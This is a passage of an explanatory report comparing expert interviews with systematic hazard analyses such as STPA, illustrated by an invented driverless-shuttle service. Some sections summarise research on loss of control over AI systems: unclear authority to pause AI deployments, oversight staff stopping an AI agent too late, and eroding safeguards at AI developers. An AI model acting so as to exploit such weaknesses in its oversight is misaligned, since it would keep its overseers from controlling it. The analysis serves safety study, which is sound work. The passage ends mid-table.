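This is still indirect evidence about capped questions, because the researchers kept the first three answers from longer lists instead of asking for only three. Those were the first answers that came to mind, whereas an expert who has to choose three to five important factors may think longer and choose better ones. The participants were also mostly listing everyday things rather than answering as experts.

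Even so, Weller and colleagues make a good case that asking each person for more answers helps more than interviewing more people. Before recruiting a thirteenth expert, the shuttle team should therefore add the answers it recorded after "anything else?" to the rest and recalculate Chao1. Those answers may already include frost on the cameras. The team should still leave out answers to the later prompts, because factors that the interviewer suggested to everyone would make the list look more complete than it is.

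## The kinds of risk that experts tend not to name

Experts almost always leave out certain dangers, so the estimate of eight missing factors doesn't include them. The reasons for these omissions range from how memory works to loyalty to an employer.

A training text from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, lists ways of finding hazards and rejects one of them, the "eyeball" approach. Companies used it for many years, but IChemE says it didn't work because it relied on the team's experience and had no structure. The text gives no figures to support this. IChemE does accept HAZID workshops, which also rely on experience but add a checklist. Asking experts for a limited number of risk factors is closer to the eyeball approach, since each expert searches their memory in any order.

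### Vivid and recent events come to mind first

People tend to judge an event as likely if they can easily recall or imagine an example of it. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events are usually easier to recall. But a recent disaster or a frightening film also makes an event easier to recall, without making it more common.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which American students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many people died each year from 41 causes. Their estimates were 564 for tornadoes, which killed about 100 people a year, and 506 for asthma, which killed about 1,900. Two newspapers from opposite coasts had a similar slant. They ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, although diseases killed about 16 times as many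 people. The coverage may have shaped people's estimates, but Slovic and colleagues note that public opinion can also shape coverage.

If a driverless bus in another town hit a cyclist a week before the shuttle interviews, several of the twelve experts might name cyclists. The team couldn't tell whether they knew something about cyclists on this route or had all read the same article. Their shared memory of the crash would also lower the estimate of how many factors are missing.

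Past events can also limit how bad an accident people can imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to plan for. Kates blamed an "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Similarly, a remote operator whose worst incident at work was a passenger breaking a wrist may struggle to picture an accident that kills five people in a tram, even when the interviewer asks about deaths.

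Most of this evidence comes from members of the public. Experts have more relevant memories to draw on and may be better at correcting for the influence of news coverage, but they don't seem to be much better at noticing what is missing.

### The fault-tree experiment

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein used one in *Fault trees: sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (1978) to test whether people notice missing branches. Their diagram of why a car might fail to start had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems.

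One group of college students saw the full diagram, and two other groups saw versions with three of the six main branches removed. All three groups were warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. They then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch would account for.

If people had noticed what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The group that saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Without those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. The students assigned most of the difference to the battery and the fuel system. The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics who had about 15 years' experience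 on average.

| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other problems" with the full diagram | With branches missing | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which is a little harsh. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", and the students only 16%. The groups of mechanics were also small, with 13 people seeing the full diagram and 16 the shortened one. Still, mechanics who saw the full diagram blamed the ignition for a quarter of all failures, so it is striking that those who saw a diagram without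 it made so little allowance for it.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested two other explanations alongside availability. The branches might be ambiguous, so that a person thinks of a faulty ignition wire but files it under "battery". Or people might assume that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it.

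The students and mechanics in the experiment received someone else's list, whereas an expert who answers an open question makes their own. So the experiment shows that people don't notice what is missing from a list once it is in front of them, but it doesn't show which risk factors experts will leave out. This is a problem when the interviewer shows an expert their own answers and asks for second thoughts, and when the team sends everyone the merged list.

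The town council knows less about shuttles than any of the experts, so it would be the least able to notice a gap. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also judged the car less likely to fail at all. Councillors might similarly think the shuttles are safer after reading a list of 20 factors than after reading a list of 28.

How the team merges the answers could also influence these readers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. If the team listed delayed video and lost connection separately, the council would probably worry more about the network, even though the experts' answers were the same.

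An expert's confidence is a poor guide to which risks they have missed. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of including the right answer, but none of the ranges did. If the engineers had judged their own accuracy correctly and made independent mistakes, all seven ranges would have missed less than 1% of the time. But they may well have made the same mistake, since they had similar training and were judging the same embankment.

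### Skills that have become automatic

People who have practised a task for years do much of it without conscious attention and struggle to describe those parts. *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues, 2008) measured how much three surgeons left out when they taught colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers.

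The researchers filmed each surgeon teaching junior doctors, and told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, each surgeon described the procedure again from memory and tried to add anything they had missed. One researcher then went through the film and questioned each surgeon in detail about their decisions, a technique called cognitive task analysis. The researcher used these interviews to compile 26 essential steps and a list of decisions, such as how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm.

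While teaching, the surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps, but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them, and described 25% to 43% of the decisions. The researcher built the checklist from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it couldn't include anything that all three left out even under questioning, and the true gap may be larger. But a single person decided which steps were essential, and another analyst might have chosen fewer.

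A later experiment, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a better checklist, because three additional surgeons helped to create it. The procedure was a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the front of the neck that opens the airway. The three experts who taught it left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, though the checklist had only five decisions. In interviews afterwards, they described 44% of the 46 items unprompted and 66% with prompting, which still left about 15 items missing.

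Yates, Feldon and Clark write in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. The figure is a summary from the description of a training course in cognitive task analysis, written by people who teach the technique. Clark also worked on the colonoscopy study. The two surgical experiments fit the figure reasonably well, but each had only three experts, so they can't establish it for other professions.

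None of these studies asked about risk. A surgeon who forgets to mention a step may still be able to name the injury that skipping it causes. But for the shuttles, an unmentioned habit could hide a risk factor completely. For example, experienced operators might always let the picture refresh once before they press "proceed", and no longer notice that they do. If this habit protects pedestrians but isn't in the written procedure, new operators would create a risk because they don't have it. The experienced operators couldn't name that risk factor until they noticed their own habit.

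### What people have in front of them

The shuttle team chose experts from different jobs because each sees only part of the service. The closest experimental evidence on such limited views comes from a comparison of documents. Stålhane and Sindre (2014), in *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, asked people without safety expertise to find hazards in a simple railway control system. Some worked from a diagram of the system and others from textual use cases, which describe step by step how someone uses the system.

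The diagram was better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, but the written account was as good or better for every other kind of hazard. Stålhane and Sindre then re-examined the data to see why people seldom or never identified certain hazards. They concluded that the choice between a diagram and a text only partly explains this, and that the analyst's focus also matters because it can steer them towards some hazards and away from others. Including a diagram in the documents wasn't enough if nothing directed people's attention to it.

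The participants knew the railway system only from the documents, while an expert brings years of other knowledge, so a single page probably affects an expert less. But a job also directs attention, and for much longer than an afternoon. An operator's shift is much like the written account, in which a shuttle stops, a request comes in and the operator answers it. A maintainer spends the day with the equipment. The operator would probably think more readily of mistakes in handling a request, and the maintainer of a camera bracket that works loose.

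The experiment also matters for the page that the interviewer gives the experts at the start. If the page describes a shuttle's journey from stop to stop, the experts will probably think about the journey and could overlook the depot, where the shuttles spend every night.

### Answers that would embarrass an employer

Some experts will deliberately leave out a danger they know about. The designer of the driving software may worry that naming the three-second window will expose the supplier to a lawsuit. The manager set the budget that pays for only one operator per shift, so naming overload means criticising their own decision.

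When experts can name only a few risks, they can easily leave out one that reflects badly on their employer. A supplier's designer can list ice, worn brakes, dirty cameras, tired operators and parked vehicles, which are all real dangers and not the supplier's fault. Every answer is honest, and nobody can tell from the full list that the designer knew of something worse. Employers' interests can also add factors. For example, a company that sells camera-cleaning equipment has good reason to send an expert who worries about dirty lenses.

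Nobody appears to have measured how many risk factors experts hold back for such reasons, so the evidence is indirect. Palm, Moen and Braut, in *Risk analyses in the intersection between patient and workplace safety*, studied HAZID workshops in a hospital's supporting services. They concluded that people directly involved in the work could describe specific risk factors in the workshops without going through the hierarchy, and that the method gave a valid bottom-up picture of risk. Their praise for this suggests that such information does not normally reach the top by itself.

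Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give a theoretical reason to expect experts to leave some risks unnamed. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They took a simple model in which people control a system that contains AI, and asked how each part could contribute to a loss of control. One answer was that people may recognise the need to restrict a system or take it offline but not do it, because their organisation depends on the revenue. Another was that decision-makers who have staked money and reputation on a project may resist acknowledging problems that would require shutting it down. A person who can't admit a problem to themselves is unlikely to name it in an interview. Barrett and colleagues reached both answers by reasoning and didn't observe anyone.

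### Five gaps to expect

These causes make experts especially likely to leave out some kinds of danger. The table lists five, each with an invented example. The list is an inference from the evidence on memory, skill and attention and from the analyses described below the table. Nobody has tested it on a panel.

| Gap | What it could look like for the shuttles | Why an expert might not name it |
|---|---|---|
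| Interactions between parts that all work | The video is slightly old, and the software ignores the flagged patch for three seconds | Nobody on the panel works with both |
| Missing feedback | The operator's screen doesn't show how old the picture is | Operators have never had this information, so they don't miss it |
| Responsibilities that nobody holds | The manager may assign a seventh shuttle to the operator, but nobody may take shuttles away from an operator who can't cope | Each expert assumes that it is someone else's job |
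| Slow erosion of safeguards | The supplier lengthens the three seconds to four, and a year later to five, to avoid needless stops | Each change is small and has a good reason |
| Situations without precedent | The town has to evacuate, and stopped shuttles block the only road out | Nobody has a memory of it |

Slovic and colleagues collected several disasters in which experts had overlooked an interaction. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables for different safety systems ran so close together that a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10, a passenger jet, hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. These cases show that good engineers can miss interactions, but not that they miss them more often than other dangers, because Slovic and colleagues chose the cases after the fact to illustrate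 the point.

Carlucci and colleagues give the fullest illustration of these gaps for AI. They used STPA and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for checking whether an early description of a system assigns every controlling task to someone. AI developers don't publish such descriptions, so the researchers wrote one for a generic developer whose staff use AI agents to write code, drawing on published safety frameworks, reports about particular models, and legislation. They then checked who makes each decision, what information that person receives, and how the decisions fit together.

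This produced about 50 separate points. Four tasks had nobody named to carry them out:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing or restricting the AI system
- reporting incidents

The second of these corresponds to duties under Californian law, so one would expect outsiders to be able to check who performs it. The documents also identified someone with the authority to widen the system's deployment, but nobody with the authority to narrow it. They described the tools that enforce the rules in more detail than the people who write the rules. Without someone responsible for the rules as a whole, nobody receives feedback on how far the rules have drifted, because downstream reviewers look at one change at a time.

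Carlucci and colleagues also found problems with feedback and timing. In one STPA scenario, safety oversight staff order an AI agent to stop, but too late. The internal decision procedure may have taken too long, or the warning may have been waiting in a queue. This could happen even if every person and tool did what the design requires.

One study of gradual change used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. It describes a developer where one set of policies governs the programmers, the AI agents, the reviewers and the monitoring. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to get work done and remove alerts that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of work to review grows. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and reduce the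 margin of safety, so safeguards meant to back each other up weaken together.

These are all gaps in published documents, and Carlucci and colleagues stress that a developer may have people in charge of all four tasks without disclosing it. No one has put the same questions to a panel of experts, so the analysis can't show that experts would have missed these gaps. An employee who has struggled to find out who was allowed to pause a deployment, for example, would probably name unclear authority first.

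Barrett and colleagues found several of the same problems with their simpler model. When several organisations could set a safety limit, perhaps none of them will feel responsible for doing so. Safeguards that were once adequate may stay the same while the AI system changes, and the people in charge may still picture the system as it was when they learned about it. The agreement between the two analyses is weaker support than agreement between independent analyses would be, since one researcher, Sean Fillingham, worked on both and both use STPA.

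Barrett and colleagues also explain that safeguards erode after a quiet period because people take the absence of accidents as proof that a safeguard was unnecessary, when they may only have been lucky. In the invented shuttle figures, delayed video kills a pedestrian once in ten years on average, so any given year has a 90% chance of passing without such a death. If the supplier doubled the risk by lengthening the three-second window, the chance would still be 82%. The operators, the manager and the supplier could all sincerely cite a year without a death as evidence that the longer window was safe, but it would be very weak evidence.

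Changes outside the system can be just as slow. Slovic and colleagues give the example of dams and levees, which made floods rarer but also encouraged people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Pedestrians who learn that the shuttles always stop for them may likewise start to step out without looking. An expert asked about the service today has no particular reason to consider how people in the town will behave in year four.

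Past accidents don't necessarily teach people to look for erosion. Barrett and colleagues, citing Leveson, describe how weaknesses can build up in an organisation for years until some event sets off an accident. Investigators who concentrate on preventing that event make a mistake, because the weaknesses remain. The event is also what people remember. An investigator on the shuttle panel may recall a collision in heavy rain and name heavy rain as a risk factor, but not mention the four years of postponed brake inspections that preceded it.

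### What experts name and a model leaves out

A systematic analysis can also miss hazards, and experts can identify some of them. Barrett and colleagues accept that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list of hazards.

An analysis based on documents can miss unwritten shortcuts, such as sending "proceed" without checking the video. FRAM requires direct observation of the work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, and they acknowledge that they therefore modelled the work as its planners imagine it. They can't say whether the drift they describe is happening, but a member of staff could quickly tell them whether exceptions are becoming more common.

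One way to learn about workarounds is to ask about ordinary days. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* examined how anaesthesia staff keep patients safe during operations. Instead of asking about critical incidents, the study showed staff charts of a busy but normal situation, with tasks on one axis and time on the other, and asked them to reflect on it. This choice makes sense because people asked about accidents tend to recall the most dramatic ones and are unlikely to mention a workaround that has succeeded 500 times.

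Commercial pressure is a less clear-cut case. STPA analysts can find it, as Barrett and colleagues did when they listed dependence on revenue as a reason for not shutting a system down. But they described it in general terms, and their model largely omits the layers of management and regulation above the immediate controllers. The shuttle team's diagram also omits the company's managers. One expert on the panel named pressure to keep to the timetable. In the interview, that person might add that the company pays the town a penalty for every departure more than three minutes late, which an analyst could miss even after working through every command in the diagram.

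Carlucci and colleagues could also have used experts' help in setting priorities. They discarded two of the patterns they had developed with FRAM, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they assumed, and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. They declined to rank the rest because that would take incident histories and workload figures that only the developers have. People inside a company know some of this from experience. A reviewer who approves 60 changes a day can tell an analyst whether the growing workload is still a theoretical concern or already keeps reviewers from reading the last 20 properly.

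## How expert lists and systematic analyses compare in tests

No published test compares a capped interview with STPA, so a team that chooses the interview can't look up how much the interview is likely to miss. The closest evidence comes from studies that compared STPA with expert workshops, or compared staff interviews with another structured method. Comparisons between structured methods also matter, because a systematic analysis is a good benchmark for interviews only if it finds most of the hazards itself.

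### Expert workshops and STPA

Engineers on British railway projects have long identified hazards by brainstorming with experts, for example in HAZID workshops, and by using fault trees and a variant of FMEA. *Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)-based methodology supported by Systems Engineering models* compares this traditional approach with a new methodology based on STPA, and concludes that the new one revealed more, particularly about how parts of the railway interact.

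This result is hard to apply to interviews. The researchers were assessing their own methodology, and they supported each step with engineering models, which may account for some of the benefit. The traditional approach was also a mixture of methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate what the experts contributed.

*Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) is about a self-steering passenger ferry with an operator in a control room on land, a system much like the shuttle service. Twelve people, including engineers, designers and mariners, met online for two hours and went through one scenario, in which a partly submerged log blocks the ferry's path and the ferry stops and requests help from the operator. At each step, the participants asked what could go wrong and what the operator would want to do.

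They found that nobody had specified when the operator had to intervene, that the alert appeared in a corner of the screen, and that there was no plan for fetching the passengers after the ferry dropped anchor. An earlier hazard analysis hadn't identified these problems, but the analysts had assumed that a safety operator would be on board, so they had little reason to think about a control room.

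Hoem and colleagues argue that their method pays more attention to the operator than established practice does. To test this, they looked at an STPA that other researchers had published for two similar ferries, rather than carrying out their own. That STPA covered technical faults, bad weather and passengers but left out the control room. They acknowledge that the result of an STPA depends heavily on where the analysts draw the system boundary. If the shuttle team started its diagram with the driving software, the diagram would leave out the operator, the command "proceed" and every row of the table, but STPA doesn't require this. STPA met every criterion on a published list for analysing autonomous ships, and the workshop method met many of them.

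Mylius examined what STPA could add to an existing list of 18 hazards, using the case of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. He chose one hazard and used STPA to look for its causes. Some of the causes he added were technical, such as a software bug. Others were human or organisational, such as a person being talked into a wrong decision, staff lacking the authority to enforce a rule, or urgent work taking priority over caution. In one scenario, nobody would receive feedback on whether a command had worked.

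An earlier safety argument for the same system hadn't made these causes explicit, though it was a sketch and wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius followed up only four unsafe control actions, chosen to illustrate a range of causes, so his selection partly explains the variety. He had no expert panel for comparison, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have revealed the same causes.

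### Interviews and structured workshops in a clinic

The most informative comparison for a team considering interviews comes from *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), though it doesn't involve STPA. The study looked at a service in north London where pharmacists monitor patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It ran two workshops on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. Each workshop had a different group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer.

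One group used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), a quick form of guided brainstorming. At each step in the diagram, the facilitators asked what would happen if staff didn't do the step properly, for example if they didn't get the list of patients. The other group used a version of FMEA for healthcare and also rated the likelihood and severity of each risk.

| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
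| Length of the workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other group's list | 11 | 14 |
| Missing from the other group's list | 33 | 42 |

Each group missed more than half of the other's risks. If a partial match counts as half, the two groups together listed about 110 different risks. Potts and colleagues used capture–recapture to estimate a total of 190, which would mean the combined list covered only 58% of them. The facilitators' experience in the first workshop could have influenced what they asked in the second, but that would have made the lists more alike.

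The SWIFT group finished by choosing the three risks it considered most important, which is similar to asking experts for a limited number of risks. Its choices were delays in referring patients, incomplete information about a patient, and mistakes in recording a blood test result. The FMEA group had listed the incomplete information and the recording mistakes but hadn't rated either as high risk. None of its risks closely matched the referral delays, although several narrower ones overlapped with them.

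The FMEA and SWIFT groups had people doing the same jobs and looked at the same diagram on the same day, but they disagreed almost completely about what mattered most. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. The SWIFT group had listed five of these in part and none in full. The seven it missed included recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who don't attend. Nine of the ten participants still thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

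Potts and colleagues compared the workshops with staff interviews from an earlier study of the service and with investigations of past incidents. The interviews and investigations both strongly indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between the clinic and other services, such as their family doctors. The workshop groups largely missed these risks because the diagram included only tasks under the clinic's control. Neither workshop group mentioned needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples.

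This is the best evidence that interviews can reveal something important that a structured method misses. But the interviewers didn't limit the number of answers, and Potts and colleagues compared the interviews with the workshops without counting matches. The diagram also came from the same earlier study as the interviews, so analysts can hear about a danger from staff and still leave it out of their model. Similarly, the shuttle team's diagram of the tram crossing omits the tram signal that one expert said sometimes goes dark.

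Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods, but few teams do, at least in radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 49 of which used a single method.

### STPA and older structured methods

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner asked 21 students in Stuttgart to identify software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to avoid a hazard. The students formed three groups of seven, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots about nearby aircraft. They had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis.

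| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced about 36% more requirements, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference. The three shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods led to the same requirement or the experimenters counted shared requirements more than once. The first is unlikely for students analysing the same brakes. In either case, the column measures how many requirements each method produced and doesn't show how many of the FMEA requirements were missing from the STPA list.

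Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the average for each method comes from only three lists. Most of the students had little experience with safety analysis. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners write down more requirements with STPA, but the scores don't account for any requirements that every group missed.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, used more experienced analysts. They started from the earlier three-week STPA of a car system that warns the driver and then brakes. A different analyst, with 20 years' experience in industry, did an FMEA using the same documents but without seeing the STPA results. The two analyses took about the same time, by a rough estimate made afterwards. The STPA identified 22 hazards and the FMEA 21.

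Sulaman and colleagues report that 13 hazards were on both lists, nine were only on the STPA list, and eight were only on the FMEA list. But in their hazard-by-hazard comparison, two STPA hazards each correspond to two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared entries on the FMEA list match only 11 on the STPA list. That leaves 11 hazards that only the STPA analyst identified, or half of the STPA list.

The STPA analyst rated seven of those 11 as catastrophic. The FMEA analyst missed the possibility of the car braking automatically for no reason. But the STPA analyst missed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest risk scores in the FMEA.

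In this study, the FMEA analyst identified about as many software errors as the STPA analyst, although supporters of STPA say that older methods can't identify them. STPA led to more detailed causes, especially for delayed or missing signals. Neither analyst identified any human errors, possibly because the driver has little to do in this system. The result may therefore not apply to the shuttles, which depend heavily on their operator.

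*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) covers the system most similar to the shuttles. Its driverless vehicles carry containers around a port and share the roads with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. A team of three researchers used STPA and a separate team of two used HAZOP, both working from the same description of the system. The teams took a similar amount of time and identified mostly similar scenarios, including commands that arrive late or in the wrong order.

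Heikkilä and colleagues compared the methods through the participants' experience instead of counting scenarios. One important difference they identified is that HAZOP analysts, unlike STPA analysts, assume the design itself is safe. By that reasoning, a HAZOP team might not question the shuttle software's three-second window, because nothing departs from the design. However, the two teams exchanged some ideas at the beginning, and only one member of the STPA team had used the method before. Both could have made the results more similar.

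*A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* summarises several other comparisons. In two reviews of methods for autonomous ships, researchers concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards. Researchers who studied mobile robots preferred STPA to an older method but recommended using both. In a study of automatic car brakes, STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM each had advantages and disadvantages.

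### The same method in different hands

In the clinic, car and port studies, different people used each method, so some of the differences between the lists may have come from the people rather than the methods. Potts and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which two groups applied FMEA to the same process of care. The groups drew similar maps of the process, but their lists shared only a few risks, and they rated the severity of those risks differently.

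*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a later study by the researchers who ran that experiment, compared FMEA results with real events. One team at each of two English hospitals used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then searched three years of incident reports and found 22 relevant ones. Thirteen of these (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common type in the reports, which neither team had identified.

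A missed dose is an omission, like the "proceed" command that never comes while a shuttle stands on the tram line. These teams overlooked it even though they had mapped the process and gone through it step by step, rather than relying on unstructured interviews. STPA might have helped, since its table has a row for missing commands.

The 59% is only a rough measure of coverage because staff don't report every incident. When Shebl and colleagues asked 56 other staff to comment on the results, only three replied. One, a senior doctor, noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

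Two teams using the same approach sometimes agree more closely. The two defence contractors found mostly the same hazards after weeks of work. More time may lead teams towards the same list, but nobody in these studies varied the time to test this.

Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards with STPA, so a fair test of interviews against STPA would need at least two STPA teams working separately. Suppose a future study found that a capped interview had identified half of the hazards in an STPA. If a second STPA team also identified only half of the first team's hazards, the interview would have done as well as repeating the STPA, for much less work.

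### What other methods found after STPA

Leveson and several colleagues used STPA to reanalyse a wheel brake system, the worked example in a guide to aircraft safety assessment, and identified hazards that the original analysis had omitted. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a system safety mailing list, accepts that reworking an example is a standard way to compare methods but warns against generalising too much from it.

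Other researchers have done the same to STPA. In 2010 the computer scientist Daniel Jackson took an example from a book by Leveson and analysed it with Alloy, a language for describing a design precisely enough for a computer to check it. He found some things that were missing from the STPA analysis. A member of Ladkin's research group then used another method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin also describes how several authors, including Leveson, redrew a well-known fault tree for a pressure vessel. His own group later produced a version that he considers obviously more complete than any of theirs.

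These cases show that even an expert's STPA can be incomplete. Each new analyst could read the previous answer before starting, so the cases don't show that the later method was better. Anyone who uses STPA to improve on an older analysis has the same advantage, including Leveson's group with the wheel brake. Ladkin mentions a common retort to such studies, that any PhD student can improve a technique until it works better on one chosen example.

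Ladkin doesn't think this excuses the older methods. If many papers contain examples of hazards that a method missed, people who use it should expect to miss some too. He considers STPA one of the better methods available, but suggests engineers could also improve a great deal by adding completeness checks to the methods they already know.

### Why a longer list isn't necessarily better

The shuttle example shows how hard it is to compare the results of interviews with those of STPA. The STPA table has one row for the operator sending "proceed" while a person is in the shuttle's path. At least six of the factors from the interviews could lead to it:

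- a delayed connection
- an overloaded operator
- a tired or distracted operator
- an operator who skips the video check
- dirty cameras
- low sun on the operator's screen

Counting factors would give the interviews six points and the STPA one. But the single factor "delayed or lost connection" could lead to the unsafe commands in three rows of the table, because the operator might be unable to send "proceed", might send it because of an old picture, or might send it too late. Counting unsafe commands could therefore give the STPA three points and the interviews one. Neither score measures how much of the danger a method covered, because the two lists divide the same dangers differently.

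The problem remains even when both lists contain hazards. In the car study, the STPA list has three separate entries for the engine's power not dropping when it should, one for each signal that might be missing. One of these corresponded to entries in the FMEA, and the study counted the other two as hazards that only STPA had identified. If the analyst had merged the three, the number of STPA-only hazards would have fallen from 11 to 9, even though the list would have covered the same hazards.

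Deciding which risks match also takes judgement. In the clinic study, two researchers first compared the lists separately. Their agreement on which risks matched was 0.48, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then added a category for partial matches and discussed their differences until they agreed. A result such as "33 risks missing" therefore depends on those discussions as well as on the workshops.

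Counting risks also gives a bruise the same weight as a death. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety* cites a SWIFT study in which participants identified 102 risks, and the researchers reported that the 20 most important recommendations covered about 75% of the total estimated risk. If that is typical, a short list could deal with most of the danger despite leaving out most of the entries. But the estimate is based on the group's understanding of the processes, so it excludes any danger that nobody identified. A short list from a capped interview could cover most of the risk or miss the worst of it, and we couldn't tell which from its length.

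FMEA teams try to account for importance by scoring each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplying the three scores. Shebl and colleagues explain why this method is unsound. The scores only rank failures, so a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4. Multiplying them also gives one-point changes unequal effects. Raising the severity from 3 to 4 when the other scores are both 8 increases the product from 192 to 256, while raising it from 8 to 9 when the other scores are 3 and 8 increases the product from 192 to only 216. Comparing two lists by the sum of their products would therefore have little meaning, even though the totals would look precise.

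### Who ran the tests, and did the extra hazards matter?

The most favourable results for STPA tend to come from people with a stake in it. Sulaman and colleagues point out that researchers who had developed STPA, or helped develop it, did most of the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one of them, Leveson, Thomas and their colleagues reported that an STPA of a Japanese cargo spacecraft identified every cause from the older analyses and some additional ones. A student in the Stuttgart research group was developing a software tool for STPA. By contrast, Sulaman and colleagues and Heikkilä and colleagues, who had invented neither of the methods they compared, found mostly similar results.

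This can happen without anyone being unfair, since people who have worked on a method for years may get more out of it than newcomers do. But they usually also know which result they want when they decide whether two hazards match. In the car study, the STPA analyst compared the two lists first, and the FMEA analyst then checked the comparison and found one more match. The same concern applies to other methods. Hoem and colleagues were promoting their own workshop method when they criticised an STPA for leaving out the control room.

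It is also unclear whether the extra hazards would ever have harmed anyone. Sulaman and colleagues rated severity, but the ratings were analysts' judgements about a system they knew from documents. None of these teams appears to have followed a system for years to see which hazards on only one list led to an accident. The comparison with hospital incident reports comes closest, but it examines what FMEA teams missed and includes no second method.

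Accidents sometimes result from hazards that an analysis missed. Ladkin describes a Boeing 777 that pitched up and down without command from the pilots after leaving Perth, Australia, in 2005. The cause was a software error that the usual methods hadn't identified and, in his view, couldn't have. But nobody has shown that an STPA before the flight would have identified it. Even less is known about what a panel of pilots and software engineers would have said.

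AI developers could collect some of the missing evidence. Mylius recommends a pilot in which one or two people carry out an STPA for a single threat and compare the results with the risks the company has identified using its current methods. The company would record the cost, the number of new scenarios and the severity of the losses those scenarios could lead to.

The shuttle team is in an even better position because it plans to do both the interviews and an STPA. It should seal the interview list before the STPA begins and use analysts who haven't seen it. Someone who took part in neither could then check which items on each list also appear on the other, with the STPA scenarios and the experts' explanations rewritten in the same format to hide their origin. After a year of service, the team could check both lists against the near misses reported by operators and passengers. One town's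 results wouldn't establish how the methods compare for other systems, but they would be the first direct comparison of the two.

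## Filling the gaps at low cost

The shuttle team can't start its STPA until the supplier hands over the design documents. It has 20 risk factors from the interviews and an estimate that at least eight are missing. It can start looking for more now, beginning with the method that takes the least work and stopping when it runs out of time. The amounts of work in this table are rough guesses for the invented service.

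| Supplement | Extra work | What it is most likely to find |
|---|---|---|
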